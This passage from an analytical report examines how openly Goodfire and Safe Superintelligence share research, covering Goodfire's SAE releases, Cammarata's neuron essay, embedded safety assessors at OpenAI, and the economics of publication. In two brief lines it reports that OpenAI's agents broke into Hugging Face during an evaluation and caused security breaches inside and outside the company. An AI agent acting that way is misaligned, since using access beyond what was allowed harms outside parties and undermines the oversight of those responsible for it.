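That plan would be the natural place for a rule about publication. No document with that name appears in Goodfire's research list up to June 2026 or in its list of company posts up to February 2026. The company may have written one under another title or kept it internal. Meanwhile, it had collected activity from a model with a trillion weights, larger than R1 and far larger than the models it had in mind when it made the promise.

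### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire launched its Ember service to the public on 23 December 2024. Early users included the Japanese company Rakuten and two firms that test AI systems, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Goodfire showed how a customer could detect an attempt to talk a model out of its safety training and respond by strengthening the model's refusal feature. It also built a classifier that used only three features and identified the mood of financial texts correctly 75% of the time. Goodfire promised in its launch post to open-source the SAEs behind the service within weeks, and did so in January.

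In April 2025 Goodfire described Ember as a general platform for many kinds of models. SVDaily reported that the company planned to release more research previews, covering image, reasoning and scientific models. Goodfire carried out at least part of this plan in May 2025, when it released a demonstration that let people paint with the concepts inside an image model.

In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its Llama posts that it had deprecated the SAE demonstration interface and the API that customers' programs used to reach the service. Deprecated software is no longer supported and may be switched off. Goodfire gave no reason in the notice. The same month, it announced its third funding round in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which described its product as now being a "model design environment" that its own researchers used and that it shared with customers on joint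 projects. Goodfire said it worked with partners "deeply and selectively" and wanted "a few select design partners". This suggests that Goodfire gave up a public service for close work with a few customers, although the company has not explicitly connected the two.

By May 2026 Goodfire's platform was called Silico, and the company asked anyone who wanted access to get in touch. Goodfire seems to have set a price for at least part of the platform, since the title of a later Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with co-founder Dan Balsam, *Thinking in Silico*, mentions a research agent at $1,000 a month.

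The change also affected people who had only used the free files, because the download page for the 70B SAE refers them to Ember for feature names. Unless Goodfire posts the names elsewhere, these users now have to recreate them. The list would be a small text file that Goodfire could easily upload.

### Research since the interface closed

Goodfire published at least as much research after it withdrew the interface. Its list has 16 entries for all of 2025 and 18 from January to 11 June 2026, one of which summarizes another. The 2026 papers cover models that detect when someone is testing them, genetic variants, and the use of interpretability tools to train a model to hallucinate less, among other topics. Goodfire also published a post on the infrastructure it uses to collect activity from a trillion-weight model.

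None of the titles after April 2025 announces another open SAE for a large language model. This is weak evidence that such releases stopped, because a paper can come with code or weights that its title does not mention. But the main releases of early 2025 were tools that people could download and use immediately, and most of what followed was papers.

Some of those papers give others enough to build on. Goodfire has published several on parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights, whereas an SAE splits up its activity. Mayner, a user of Goodfire's platform, tested the method in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, which he shared on the company's site. He kept the released training objectives and model recipes fixed and changed only how the method groups small pieces of a network into mechanisms. He had predicted that a measure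 based on the network's sensitivity to changes would do better than one based on which pieces are active together, but it did not. Outsiders can run a test like this only if the company publishes more than a description of its results.

### Cammarata's essay

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata questioned one of the main reasons for building SAEs.

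Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which does little harm if they rarely come up together. Cammarata helped establish this view, but he now thinks the field, himself included, misread the evidence. In his account, a neuron starts with one concept and grows offshoots from it, a process he calls recursive generalisation.

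Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, though for years researchers took it as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. He also describes a language model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

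Cammarata tested the idea on Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. He considered separately each of the two directions, or poles, in which a neuron's value can move. According to results of this preliminary audit quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, and has promised details in a companion paper.

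In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, Hindustan Times reported. The margin of error is only about four percentage points, so the 70% figure depends less on chance than on how generously he decides that a neuron has one main meaning.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata judges this too generously. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought several of the examples still looked like mixtures of meanings. His objection is serious because someone free to choose any description can nearly always find one that fits a list of examples. A good description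 should also predict what the neuron will ignore, and Cammarata's V shape does this reasonably well, since the neuron does not respond to snails or to a dobermann's face. Goodfire used a suitable general test in 2024, when it scored the names of SAE features by whether a language model could use them to pick out the right texts from decoys. Similar scores for the Qwen neurons would answer much of Nanda's objection.

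Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would make a whole model safe. He worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what each neuron does. A neuron that detects pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when active with another neuron, and a researcher who had named both correctly could still miss the danger.

Mowshowitz warned against describing the result as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures come from different models. People at OpenAI, including Dean Ball, gave some of the warmest praise, but Ball also wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may well be wrong, or may be right about the finding but wrong about what it means.

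Independent work supports part of the claim. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computations as SAE features are. They used this to build a method for tracing which neurons contribute to an output. Their result suggests that researchers can sometimes work with neurons without an SAE, but it does not establish Cammarata's stronger claim that each neuron has a single meaning.

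Outsiders can already check some of this, because InceptionV1, GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B are available to download. They can look at the same neurons and propose different descriptions. They cannot reproduce the 90% figure without the companion paper, which had not appeared when the essay came out. They would need to know which neurons Cammarata examined, what he counted as one job, and how the AI tools that helped him worked. Some of his examples are also harder to look up, such as a neuron for words beginning with "pr" in what he describes only as a frontier language model.

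Cammarata's essay is still a notable thing for a company to publish because, if he is right, SAEs matter less than Goodfire's early products implied, and rivals can start reading neurons directly without repeating the months of work that led him there. Goodfire published the idea and many of the examples before the procedure.

### Researchers inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire and three organisations that test AI systems for safety risks, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, would assess its models from inside the company. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

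Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to analyse OpenAI's models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will look for unwanted behaviour, trace its causes and help to correct it. The Chinese technology site IT之家, summarising Goodfire's announcement, reported that the company calls this model forensics. The aim is to find problems in a model's internal computations that OpenAI's usual monitoring may miss. The researchers will have deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems, including signals from inside the models as they train.

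The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. ITPro reported that Goodfire would publish what it discovers, but IT之家 reported that it would gradually release some of its results. The second account is more plausible, because much of what Goodfire learns will concern unreleased models and private training methods.

The other assessors' terms are more specific, and Mowshowitz reproduced many of them in a second post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. According to the post, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has six weeks and may not share results about internal-only models with the public. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run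 and set its own priorities, within limits.

Goodfire has not announced how many reports it will publish, when, or under what rules for redaction. Mother Jones judged its terms the vaguest of the four in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If Goodfire publishes nothing for a year, readers will not know whether it found nothing, has not finished, or could not get permission. Apollo's terms would at least let Apollo explain a gap.

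Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. That seems right, since Goodfire's main task is to help a client improve its models, and the client gets the results first. The work could still make the models safer. The arrangement also gives OpenAI a potential interest in what Goodfire publishes, and according to press reports, OpenAI had already discussed buying the company.

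Critics also objected to the programme as a whole. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

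### Has Goodfire become less open?

It has become less open with its tools, but it publishes at least as much research as before.

| Item | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers and posts | 2 in 2024, 16 in all of 2025 | 18 by 11 June, then Cammarata's essay in October | More open |
| Trained SAEs | Two for Llama, two for R1 | Same files; no title announces a successor for a large language model | Little new |
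| Names of Llama features | Through Ember | Goodfire has deprecated the interface that supplied them | Less open |
| Hosted tools | Ember, open to the public | Silico, on request or for a fee | Less open |
| Training infrastructure | Kept in-house | Kept in-house, with a post describing part of it | About the same |
| Features removed as harmful | Safety researchers may ask for them | No announced change | The same |
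| Written rule on what to publish | None public | None public | The same |
| Work with customers | Some published | Some published; OpenAI sees its findings first | Uncertain |

The research count is a rough measure because Goodfire raised far more money and hired more people in this period, so it may have both published more papers and withheld more results. Unlike Conjecture, it has no public scheme for secret and private projects, from which outsiders could at least learn how it decides what to withhold.

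Customer work is the hardest item to judge. Goodfire has often published results from it, including work for Rakuten on detecting personal data, two studies of Arc Institute's DNA model Evo 2, and a class of possible Alzheimer's markers that it found in a model built by the company Prima Mente. But these were successes that the partners had good reason to publicise. Goodfire's work at OpenAI will partly consist of finding faults in OpenAI's unreleased models, and the earlier projects are a poor guide to how much of that will become public.

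## How much does Safe Superintelligence let anyone see?

Conjecture publishes its rules and Goodfire lets people download some of its models, but Safe Superintelligence (SSI) does neither. In the two years after its launch in June 2024, SSI published no research, and its website had little beyond a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

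### What SSI has made public

SSI has told the public about itself in four ways:

- A founding statement of just over 200 words, which describes its aim and how it means to work.
- News of its funding. Singh reported that SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, and 机器之心 that it raised another $2 billion in 2025. Nvidia's investment followed in July 2026.
- A call for recruits. The founding statement ends by inviting engineers and researchers to join "a lean, cracked team" (cracked is slang for exceptionally skilled), but does not describe any project they would work on.
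- Interviews with Ilya Sutskever, its chief executive, including a long one in November 2025.

In its founding statement, SSI promised to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It said it would treat safety and capabilities together, as technical problems that need scientific breakthroughs. It did not define safety, describe a method, or explain how it would know that safety was ahead.

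SSI also said that staying out of the market would spare it the distraction of product cycles, and that its business model would insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. This explains the lack of a product better than the lack of papers. A company that sells a chatbot has to keep improving it to keep its customers, but a company with nothing to sell this year loses no sales by publishing. SSI could argue that larger rivals would take up the ideas it published, creating the competition it wants to avoid, but it did not make that argument in the statement.

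When the company launched, Hetzner (2024) noted in *Fortune* that the founders had also not explained how they would earn a return for their investors, or whether they would cap profits, as OpenAI did at the time. Sutskever still had no answer in November 2025. He said that SSI was focusing on research for now and that it would become clear how to make money.

### What Sutskever would not discuss

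That remark comes from his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. For most of it Sutskever talked freely about what is wrong with current AI. He thinks the basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people, meaning that what they learn in one setting carries over poorly to another. He compared today's models to a more extreme version of a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. He thinks a student who also did well after only 100 hours of practice will probably have the better career.

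Sutskever also explained one possible improvement, the value function. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the steps that led to a good score more likely. If the task takes thousands of steps, the model learns nothing until the end. A value function estimates along the way how well the attempt is going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he said that anything they achieve is also possible without them, only more slowly. Value functions are an old idea, so he revealed no secrets by describing them.

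Patel then asked how training would have to change for models to learn as people do. Sutskever replied that he had many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely, and this is one of them". He thought it could probably be done, because people are proof that it is possible, unless human neurons do more computing than researchers think. He ended by saying that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail".

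Sutskever did not explain the circumstances. He did not mention the danger of spreading the idea or the advantage it might give a competitor, and Patel only joked that nobody listened to the podcast. The Decoder (2025) reported him as saying that people can no longer speak freely about such things, which is a little broader than what he said. He later posted a clarification on X, but it was about scaling. He expected larger models to keep improving while still missing "something important".

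Other parts of the interview hint at both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy. Sutskever said there were now more companies than ideas "by quite a bit", because the success of scaling had led everyone to do the same thing. If ideas are that scarce, a good one is the main asset of a company with less money than its rivals, which is a commercial reason to keep it secret. But an idea that would let machines learn like people would also be the sort of information that Conjecture's policy required staff to treat as hazardous.

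The same idea may be central to SSI's work on safety. Sutskever suggested that alignment is hard partly because a model's grasp of human values and its ability to pursue them are both fragile, and he asked whether both might be cases of unreliable generalisation. For example, a model trained to be honest with customers might fail to carry that honesty over to the reports it writes for managers. A better way of generalising might fix this, and would also make the model more capable at everything else. On this view, SSI cannot publish its safety method without revealing its capability method, because they are the same.

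The best argument for SSI's silence that can be drawn from Sutskever's remarks, though he did not make it himself, justifies withholding the company's method and little else. SSI could train a small model, test whether it sticks to what it has learned when the situation changes, and publish the results without the training procedure. Readers could not reproduce the work, but they would know what SSI had measured.

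Sutskever was more open about his goals. He would like the first very powerful systems to care about sentient life. He thinks this may be easier to achieve than making them care only about humans, since the AI would itself be sentient and might understand others the same way it understands itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such a system might not keep humans in charge. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He also thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help a great deal, but he did not know how to do it. Readers can debate these views, but his statements do not show whether SSI has any way to achieve his goals.

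Because SSI publishes so little, outsiders look for evidence in who leaves. Daniel Gross, a co-founder and the company's first chief executive, had gone to Meta, and Patel asked why he would do that if SSI were making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Meta had tried to buy SSI while SSI was raising money. He said that he had refused, that Gross had in a sense accepted and so made money sooner, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. This explanation is believable, but it doesn't show whether the research is going well. Sutskever said that SSI had made quite good progress over the past year, but gave no example.

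### One release or many

SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning it intends to build a safe superintelligence without first selling a series of weaker systems. When Patel asked whether this was still the plan, Sutskever said "maybe" and gave arguments on both sides.

The plan's advantage is that a company that stays out of the market avoids the difficult trade-offs of competing and can concentrate on research until it is ready to appear. But building superintelligence might take a long time, which is a practical reason to release something earlier. He also saw value in letting the world see powerful AI, because watching a system do something affects people far more than reading an essay about it.

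Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, so the choice was about what to release first. He compared superintelligence to a very able 15-year-old who goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. This means that some of the learning, with its mistakes, would take place after release.

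Later in the interview he said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI in steps and ahead of time, though he hedged about whether this would affect SSI's plans. He argued that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine much more powerful systems, so somebody has to show them. This is a safety argument for being more open, at least about what the systems can do.

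Showing a system also gives others information. Patel suggested that whoever first built a humanlike learner would reveal to everyone else how to do it. Sutskever thought the method would stay unclear, but that others would learn that "something different is possible" and start working out how. Connor Leahy had used a similar point to defend releasing models that were already well known to exist. For a company with a new kind of model that outsiders haven't seen, the same reasoning favours silence until the last moment.

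### What Nvidia saw

On 27 July 2026 SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. In their joint press release (NVIDIA, 2026), the companies wrote that SSI had spent two years "quietly advancing a new research direction" and that Nvidia had decided to invest after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". SSI has therefore confirmed that it restricts who sees its work and that it can make exceptions.

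Nvidia's investment and access to its new Vera Rubin systems will let SSI increase its computing power by an order of magnitude. SSI expects to do this within 12 months, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Dina also points out that the company had no product. It-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* traces the reported $5 billion figure to both Bloomberg and Reuters. The figure fits the others fairly well, since Sutskever had said SSI raised $3 billion before the investment.

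The deal also suggests that SSI thinks its small experiments worked, and that Nvidia agreed. In November Sutskever had played down SSI's need for more computing power. He pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 image model he helped create, ran on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He thought SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was correct. Eight months later he said in the release that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

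Nvidia's agreement is real evidence, because a chip company has experts who can tell a promising training method from a poor one, and it reportedly staked billions on its view. But Nvidia was judging whether the research would work at scale, and the companies did not claim that it had examined whether the resulting system would be safe. They did not describe what Nvidia saw, who saw it, or whether those people may talk about it. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the answer. In *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, the Israeli business newspaper Globes considers it likely that SSI will pay the money back by buying graphics processors.

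SSI and Nvidia agreed to work together on Nvidia's current and future hardware, drawing on SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI". Nvidia sells chips to many of SSI's competitors, so SSI's ideas could influence hardware those competitors will use. The companies did not say in the release which ideas SSI will share.

The only outsider that SSI has publicly confirmed giving access to its research is a company that was deciding whether to buy its shares and sell it computers. Conjecture, by contrast, had planned to consult alignment researchers about its restricted work. Other SSI investors may also have seen some of the research. Globes lists Alphabet, the owner of SSI's direct competitor Google, as an investor, but owning shares does not by itself entitle a company to read the research.

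### The model that investors expected in August

A few weeks after the Nvidia deal, several people suggested that SSI was about to release its first model. SSI did not announce one, and Sutskever said nothing.

| Who | What they claimed | Did they name SSI? |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Baker, founder of Atreides, an investor in SSI | SSI would release its first model in August | Yes |
| Martin Casado, partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in SSI | He had just received access to a new model, which would be the year's most important release | No |
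| Andrew Curran, an AI commentator | Unverified rumours that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning | No |
| A researcher at the University of Toronto, unnamed in the report | He had tried a model from an anonymous company, and it seemed to know everything he had written in 15 years | No |

Baker's claim is the strongest because he named the company and, as an investor, might know its plans. He made it on a podcast in early August, according to 机器之心, and on 26 August Globes reported that he expected a launch by early the following week. He also stood to gain from excitement about SSI, and Globes wrote that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The other three claims do not name SSI, so linking them to it is an assumption. 机器之心 thought it logical that Casado would see SSI's model early, since his firm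 had invested. That is reasonable, but a large venture firm gets early access to many companies' models.

The rumours did have a common subject. An ordinary language model stops learning when its training ends. If a user gives it a document, it can refer to the text during that conversation, but its weights stay the same. Globes reported that SSI seemed to have found a way to update the weights while the model reads. The simplest form of this idea, whatever SSI may actually do, takes the current weights θ and a new text x and computes

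θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ; x),

where L measures how badly the model predicts x, ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would make that error grow fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The model then goes on with θ′ in place of θ. The difficulty is to repeat this thousands of times without the model losing what it knew before.

This matches what Sutskever had said about a system that learns on the job, which makes the rumour plausible, but anyone who had heard the interview could have guessed the same thing. Experts whom Globes cited thought that such a model should also be safer, but the newspaper wrote that it was not at all certain SSI had managed to build a safer AI. Continual learning would make safety harder to test in one respect, because a model that customers had used for a month would no longer be the one the company had checked.

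SSI had not launched a model by the end of August. When Singh described the neolabs in October, SSI still had a large sum of money and a stated aim, but no model. No release had come to light by December 2026. This is good evidence that SSI did not launch a model publicly, because the press was waiting for one. It is weaker evidence that SSI published no research, since a technical paper can appear without news coverage. It also doesn't rule out that some of the people in the table had used a private version.

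### Can anyone check SSI's claim about safety?

SSI's central promise is that safety will stay ahead of capabilities, but nobody outside the company and its chosen partners can check this at present. The promise compares two things that have no common unit. To test it, an outsider would need to know how SSI measures each one and see results for both from the same system. SSI has published neither. Outsiders are left with Sutskever's record, which includes AlexNet and the GPT models, and investors' willingness to fund the company. His record is a good reason to expect capable systems, but a much weaker guide to whether they will be safe.

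Other neolabs have shown more. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, had raised $2 billion, less than SSI, and also describes research as part of its work. Its *Inkling* (2026), published on 15 July, announced a language model with 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active at a time. The company released all the weights, along with benchmark results, a section on safety and a model card describing the model and its limits. Researchers can run Inkling and look for failures that the company missed, though releasing it does not make it safe. The company also sells a platform for customising models, so it benefits when people use Inkling. SSI has no such product, and so no similar commercial reason to release anything.

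Competitors have the same problem as researchers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, includes the complaint that OpenAI has to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It did not name SSI. OpenAI proposed that companies measure progress partly by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

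PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, and a better model has a lower one. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation of a model's IQ. It published its own figures over time, though it considered them commercially sensitive, and proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass agreed thresholds.

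SSI could publish a figure like this without describing its method. Others could learn from perplexity how close SSI was to a threshold, and therefore when to ask for evidence, though it would not show that a system was safe. Competitors could also learn whether SSI's approach worked, and Sutskever expects that kind of information to set them searching. OpenAI could benefit from seeing rivals' figures.

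A private assessment would reveal less. SSI could let safety researchers examine its systems under a confidentiality agreement and publish their judgement without the technical details, much as Apollo Research is to do at OpenAI. SSI has announced no such arrangement, but its dealings with Nvidia show that it can let outsiders see its research without making it public. In the interview, Sutskever predicted that fierce competitors would begin to cooperate on safety as AI grew more powerful, and he saw a small joint effort by OpenAI and Anthropic as the start of that cooperation.

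## What do investors gain or lose when research is published?

SSI has published no research, while Goodfire publishes several papers a month. Investors in both companies hope to sell their shares later at a higher price. Economists have described several ways that publishing can raise or lower that price, and the effect depends largely on what the company sells.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

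Suppose a founder discovers how to halve the cost of training a language model and tries to sell the idea to a large developer. The developer won't pay until it knows what the idea is, but once the founder explains it, the developer can use it without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, now called Arrow's paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), where he wanted to explain why private firms do too little research. Reusing information costs almost nothing, so society does best when everyone can use it freely, but a firm that gives away its discoveries earns nothing from them directly.

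James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in *Expropriation and Inventions* (1994) that a founder who has told one developer an idea still has some bargaining power. If one developer using the idea alone would earn $100 million, but two competing on price would earn $30 million each, the developer who has heard the idea would pay up to $70 million to stop the founder from telling the other. The founder can threaten to tell the other developer only while the idea is still secret from everyone else.

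Arrow's paradox therefore predicts that a company selling only a future result will keep its research from the public but show it privately to a few chosen buyers or investors. SSI, for example, let Nvidia see its research before Nvidia invested. Nvidia still paid, perhaps because of a confidentiality agreement, though neither company has mentioned one, or because it needed SSI's staff to carry out the work.

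Investors can also avoid the paradox by judging the people instead of the idea. SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to a timeline by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Within a year investors put its value at $32 billion, although SSI had published no roadmap. Kotite and Rosenberg, partners at the venture firm Radical Ventures, wrote in *The Rise of NeoLabs* that investors cared less about what SSI had demonstrated than about "whom they had assembled" and what those people were pursuing. Ilya Sutskever had earned his reputation largely through papers he published elsewhere, including the one on AlexNet, so SSI could be secretive partly because his earlier employers had let him publish.

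The paradox is less of a problem for a company that sells tools, because customers can try a hosted tool and see that it works without learning how the company built it. We would therefore expect such a company to share its results but keep secret how it produces them. Goodfire did something close to this with DeepSeek R1, releasing the SAEs but withholding the software that produced them.

### Patents, secrecy and publication

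An inventor with a patent can explain an idea to a buyer and still stop the buyer from using it for free. But patents protect AI training methods poorly, because a rival would use the method inside its own data centre, where the patent's owner cannot see it. American courts have also rejected many software patents for claiming abstract ideas since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*.

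Companies in other industries also rely heavily on secrecy. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh reported a 1994 survey of nearly 1,500 industrial research laboratories in the United States. Managers said secrecy had effectively protected about half of their new products, and patents about a third. For new manufacturing processes, the shares were about half for secrecy and about a quarter for patents. The survey is old and did not cover AI, but a training method is like a manufacturing process in that customers see only the result.

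An AI company's practical choice is therefore usually between secrecy and publication. Suppose a secret method earns the company v dollars a year until a rival finds it independently, which happens at a rate of h times a year on average. If the company discounts future money at a rate r, the secret is worth

v / (r + h).

If the secret earns the company $10 million a year (v) and the discount rate is 10% (r), it is worth about $9 million when rivals need a year on average to find it (h = 1), and about $33 million when they need five (h = 0.2). The company gains by publishing if the customers, recruits and reputation from a paper are worth more than the secret.

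This model predicts that a company selling interpretability tools will publish its research, because many other groups work on the same problems and publish, as Arora and colleagues did months before Nick Cammarata's essay. It predicts that a company selling a future result will keep its research secret if its idea is as unusual as SSI claims its own is. If Sutskever is right about how rivals would react, even a demonstration would raise h and make the secret less valuable.

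### Scientists who accept lower pay to publish

Secrecy can also make researchers more expensive to hire. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied job offers to biologists finishing postdoctoral positions. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both high salaries and the freedom to publish, so comparing pay between people is misleading. Employers who let their scientists publish offered roughly 25% less.

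This finding predicts some openness from both kinds of company, since they recruit from the same small group of researchers. But the saving matters much less to a company with a lot of money and few staff. Globes reported that SSI had raised $7 billion and had just over 50 employees, or nearly $140 million per employee. SSI could easily pay researchers a quarter more not to publish. Goodfire has raised about $207 million, so a lower wage bill would help it more.

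Researchers also differ in how much they care about publishing. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach found that some doctoral students in science and engineering said they would give up a lot to publish, and others very little. A secretive company could recruit the second group without paying extra. It might also attract people who think publishing is dangerous, as Conjecture presumably did.

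### Giving away one product to sell another

A company may profit from giving something away if people then buy something else to use with it. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, 2002) concludes that a firm has reason to release a program when the extra profit from a related product exceeds what it could have earned by selling the program.

Suppose a customer needs both an SAE and a hosted platform to run it on. If the SAE costs s thousand dollars and the platform p thousand, 100 − s − p customers will buy the pair. The platform's owner earns

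p(100 − s − p).

If another firm charges $20,000 for the SAE, the platform's best price is $40,000, which brings in 40 customers and $1.6 million. If the SAE is free, the best price is $50,000, which brings in 50 customers and $2.5 million. A company that owns both products can also earn $2.5 million by charging $50,000 in total, however it divides the price. In this example, it therefore loses no revenue by making its SAE free. It gains if the free files attract new customers and loses if people use them without its platform.

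This theory predicts that a company selling tools will be open about whatever makes them more useful. Goodfire's early 2025 releases fit well, because users of the larger Llama SAE needed Ember to get the feature names. The theory would also explain why Goodfire seems to have made no such releases since closing its public service, but the timing fits only loosely, because the last release came about ten months before Goodfire announced the closure. A company whose only offering is a future result has nothing to sell alongside its research, so the theory gives it no reason to publish until it has a product.

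Some investors think data is the most valuable thing to keep private. The venture firm NEA lists three things that can protect a neolab from competitors, and the first is the collection of texts it trains its models on. A model trained on protein structures or German legal code, for example, becomes cheaper to improve each time the company trains it further. An investor who agrees would worry more about releasing the training data than about publishing a paper on methods.

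### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million round in April 2025. It put in $1 million, its first direct investment in another start-up, according to IT之家's summary of a report by The Information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the investment in a statement carried by Silicon Valley Daily, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning neural networks into systems that people can understand and steer.

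That explanation fits the size of the stake. If Goodfire's shares rose twentyfold, Anthropic would make $19 million, but a better way to inspect its own models could be worth far more. Publication helps an investor that wants to use the research. Anthropic's published notes had already helped Goodfire train its first SAE. Companies sometimes buy small stakes to get private access to research, but nothing public suggests that Anthropic did.

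The venture firms talked more about customers. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, which led the 2025 round, said Goodfire would help businesses understand and control their AI systems. B Capital led the next round, in February 2026. Its partner Yanda Erlich, who had worked at Weights & Biases, a seller of software for tracking machine learning experiments, said he had watched thousands of teams struggle to understand why their models behaved as they did. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports his remarks, though its text gives the amount as $150 million. Neither investor mentioned publication or secrecy in these remarks. The article's list of investors doesn't name Anthropic but ends with "others", so Anthropic may have invested again.

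### OpenAI's approach to Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's own agents had caused security breaches inside and outside it. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. IT之家 added that a senior OpenAI executive had suggested paying more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. These details come from unnamed people. The suggested price was over four times Goodfire's valuation in its February funding round, so investors in that round could have roughly quadrupled their money within a year.

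The two companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Their investors' view has not been reported. In November Goodfire began working inside OpenAI as one of its embedded assessors, so it gained OpenAI as a client while keeping its others.

Because Goodfire is independent, it has reasons both to publish and to keep secrets. Other developers are more likely to hire it if they can read and judge its methods, but they will also expect it to protect what it learns about their models. If OpenAI had owned Goodfire, it could have kept future tools from its rivals. By Anton and Yao's reasoning, part of the $5 billion may have paid for that exclusivity, though nobody has reported this.

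OpenAI's interest suggests that publishing had not ruined Goodfire's value. Anyone could already read its papers and download its SAEs, so a buyer would have been paying mainly for staff, software and future work. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The talks began in the summer and Cammarata's essay came out in October, so the essay did not attract the offer. Cammarata had worked at OpenAI, and Altman may have heard about his findings privately. Goodfire published the essay within months of the talks, so either its managers did not think publication would lower the company's price, or they no longer expected to sell.

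### Pressure on SSI

When SSI launched, its founders wrote that "our team, investors, and business model are all aligned", as Hetzner reported. Two years later Globes suggested that some investors had become impatient and were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It named eight backers, including Alphabet, Sequoia and Nvidia, but did not say which were pressing him. It introduced the claim with "it is estimated", and the Hebrew original, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, is just as vague. No investor has confirmed the claim.

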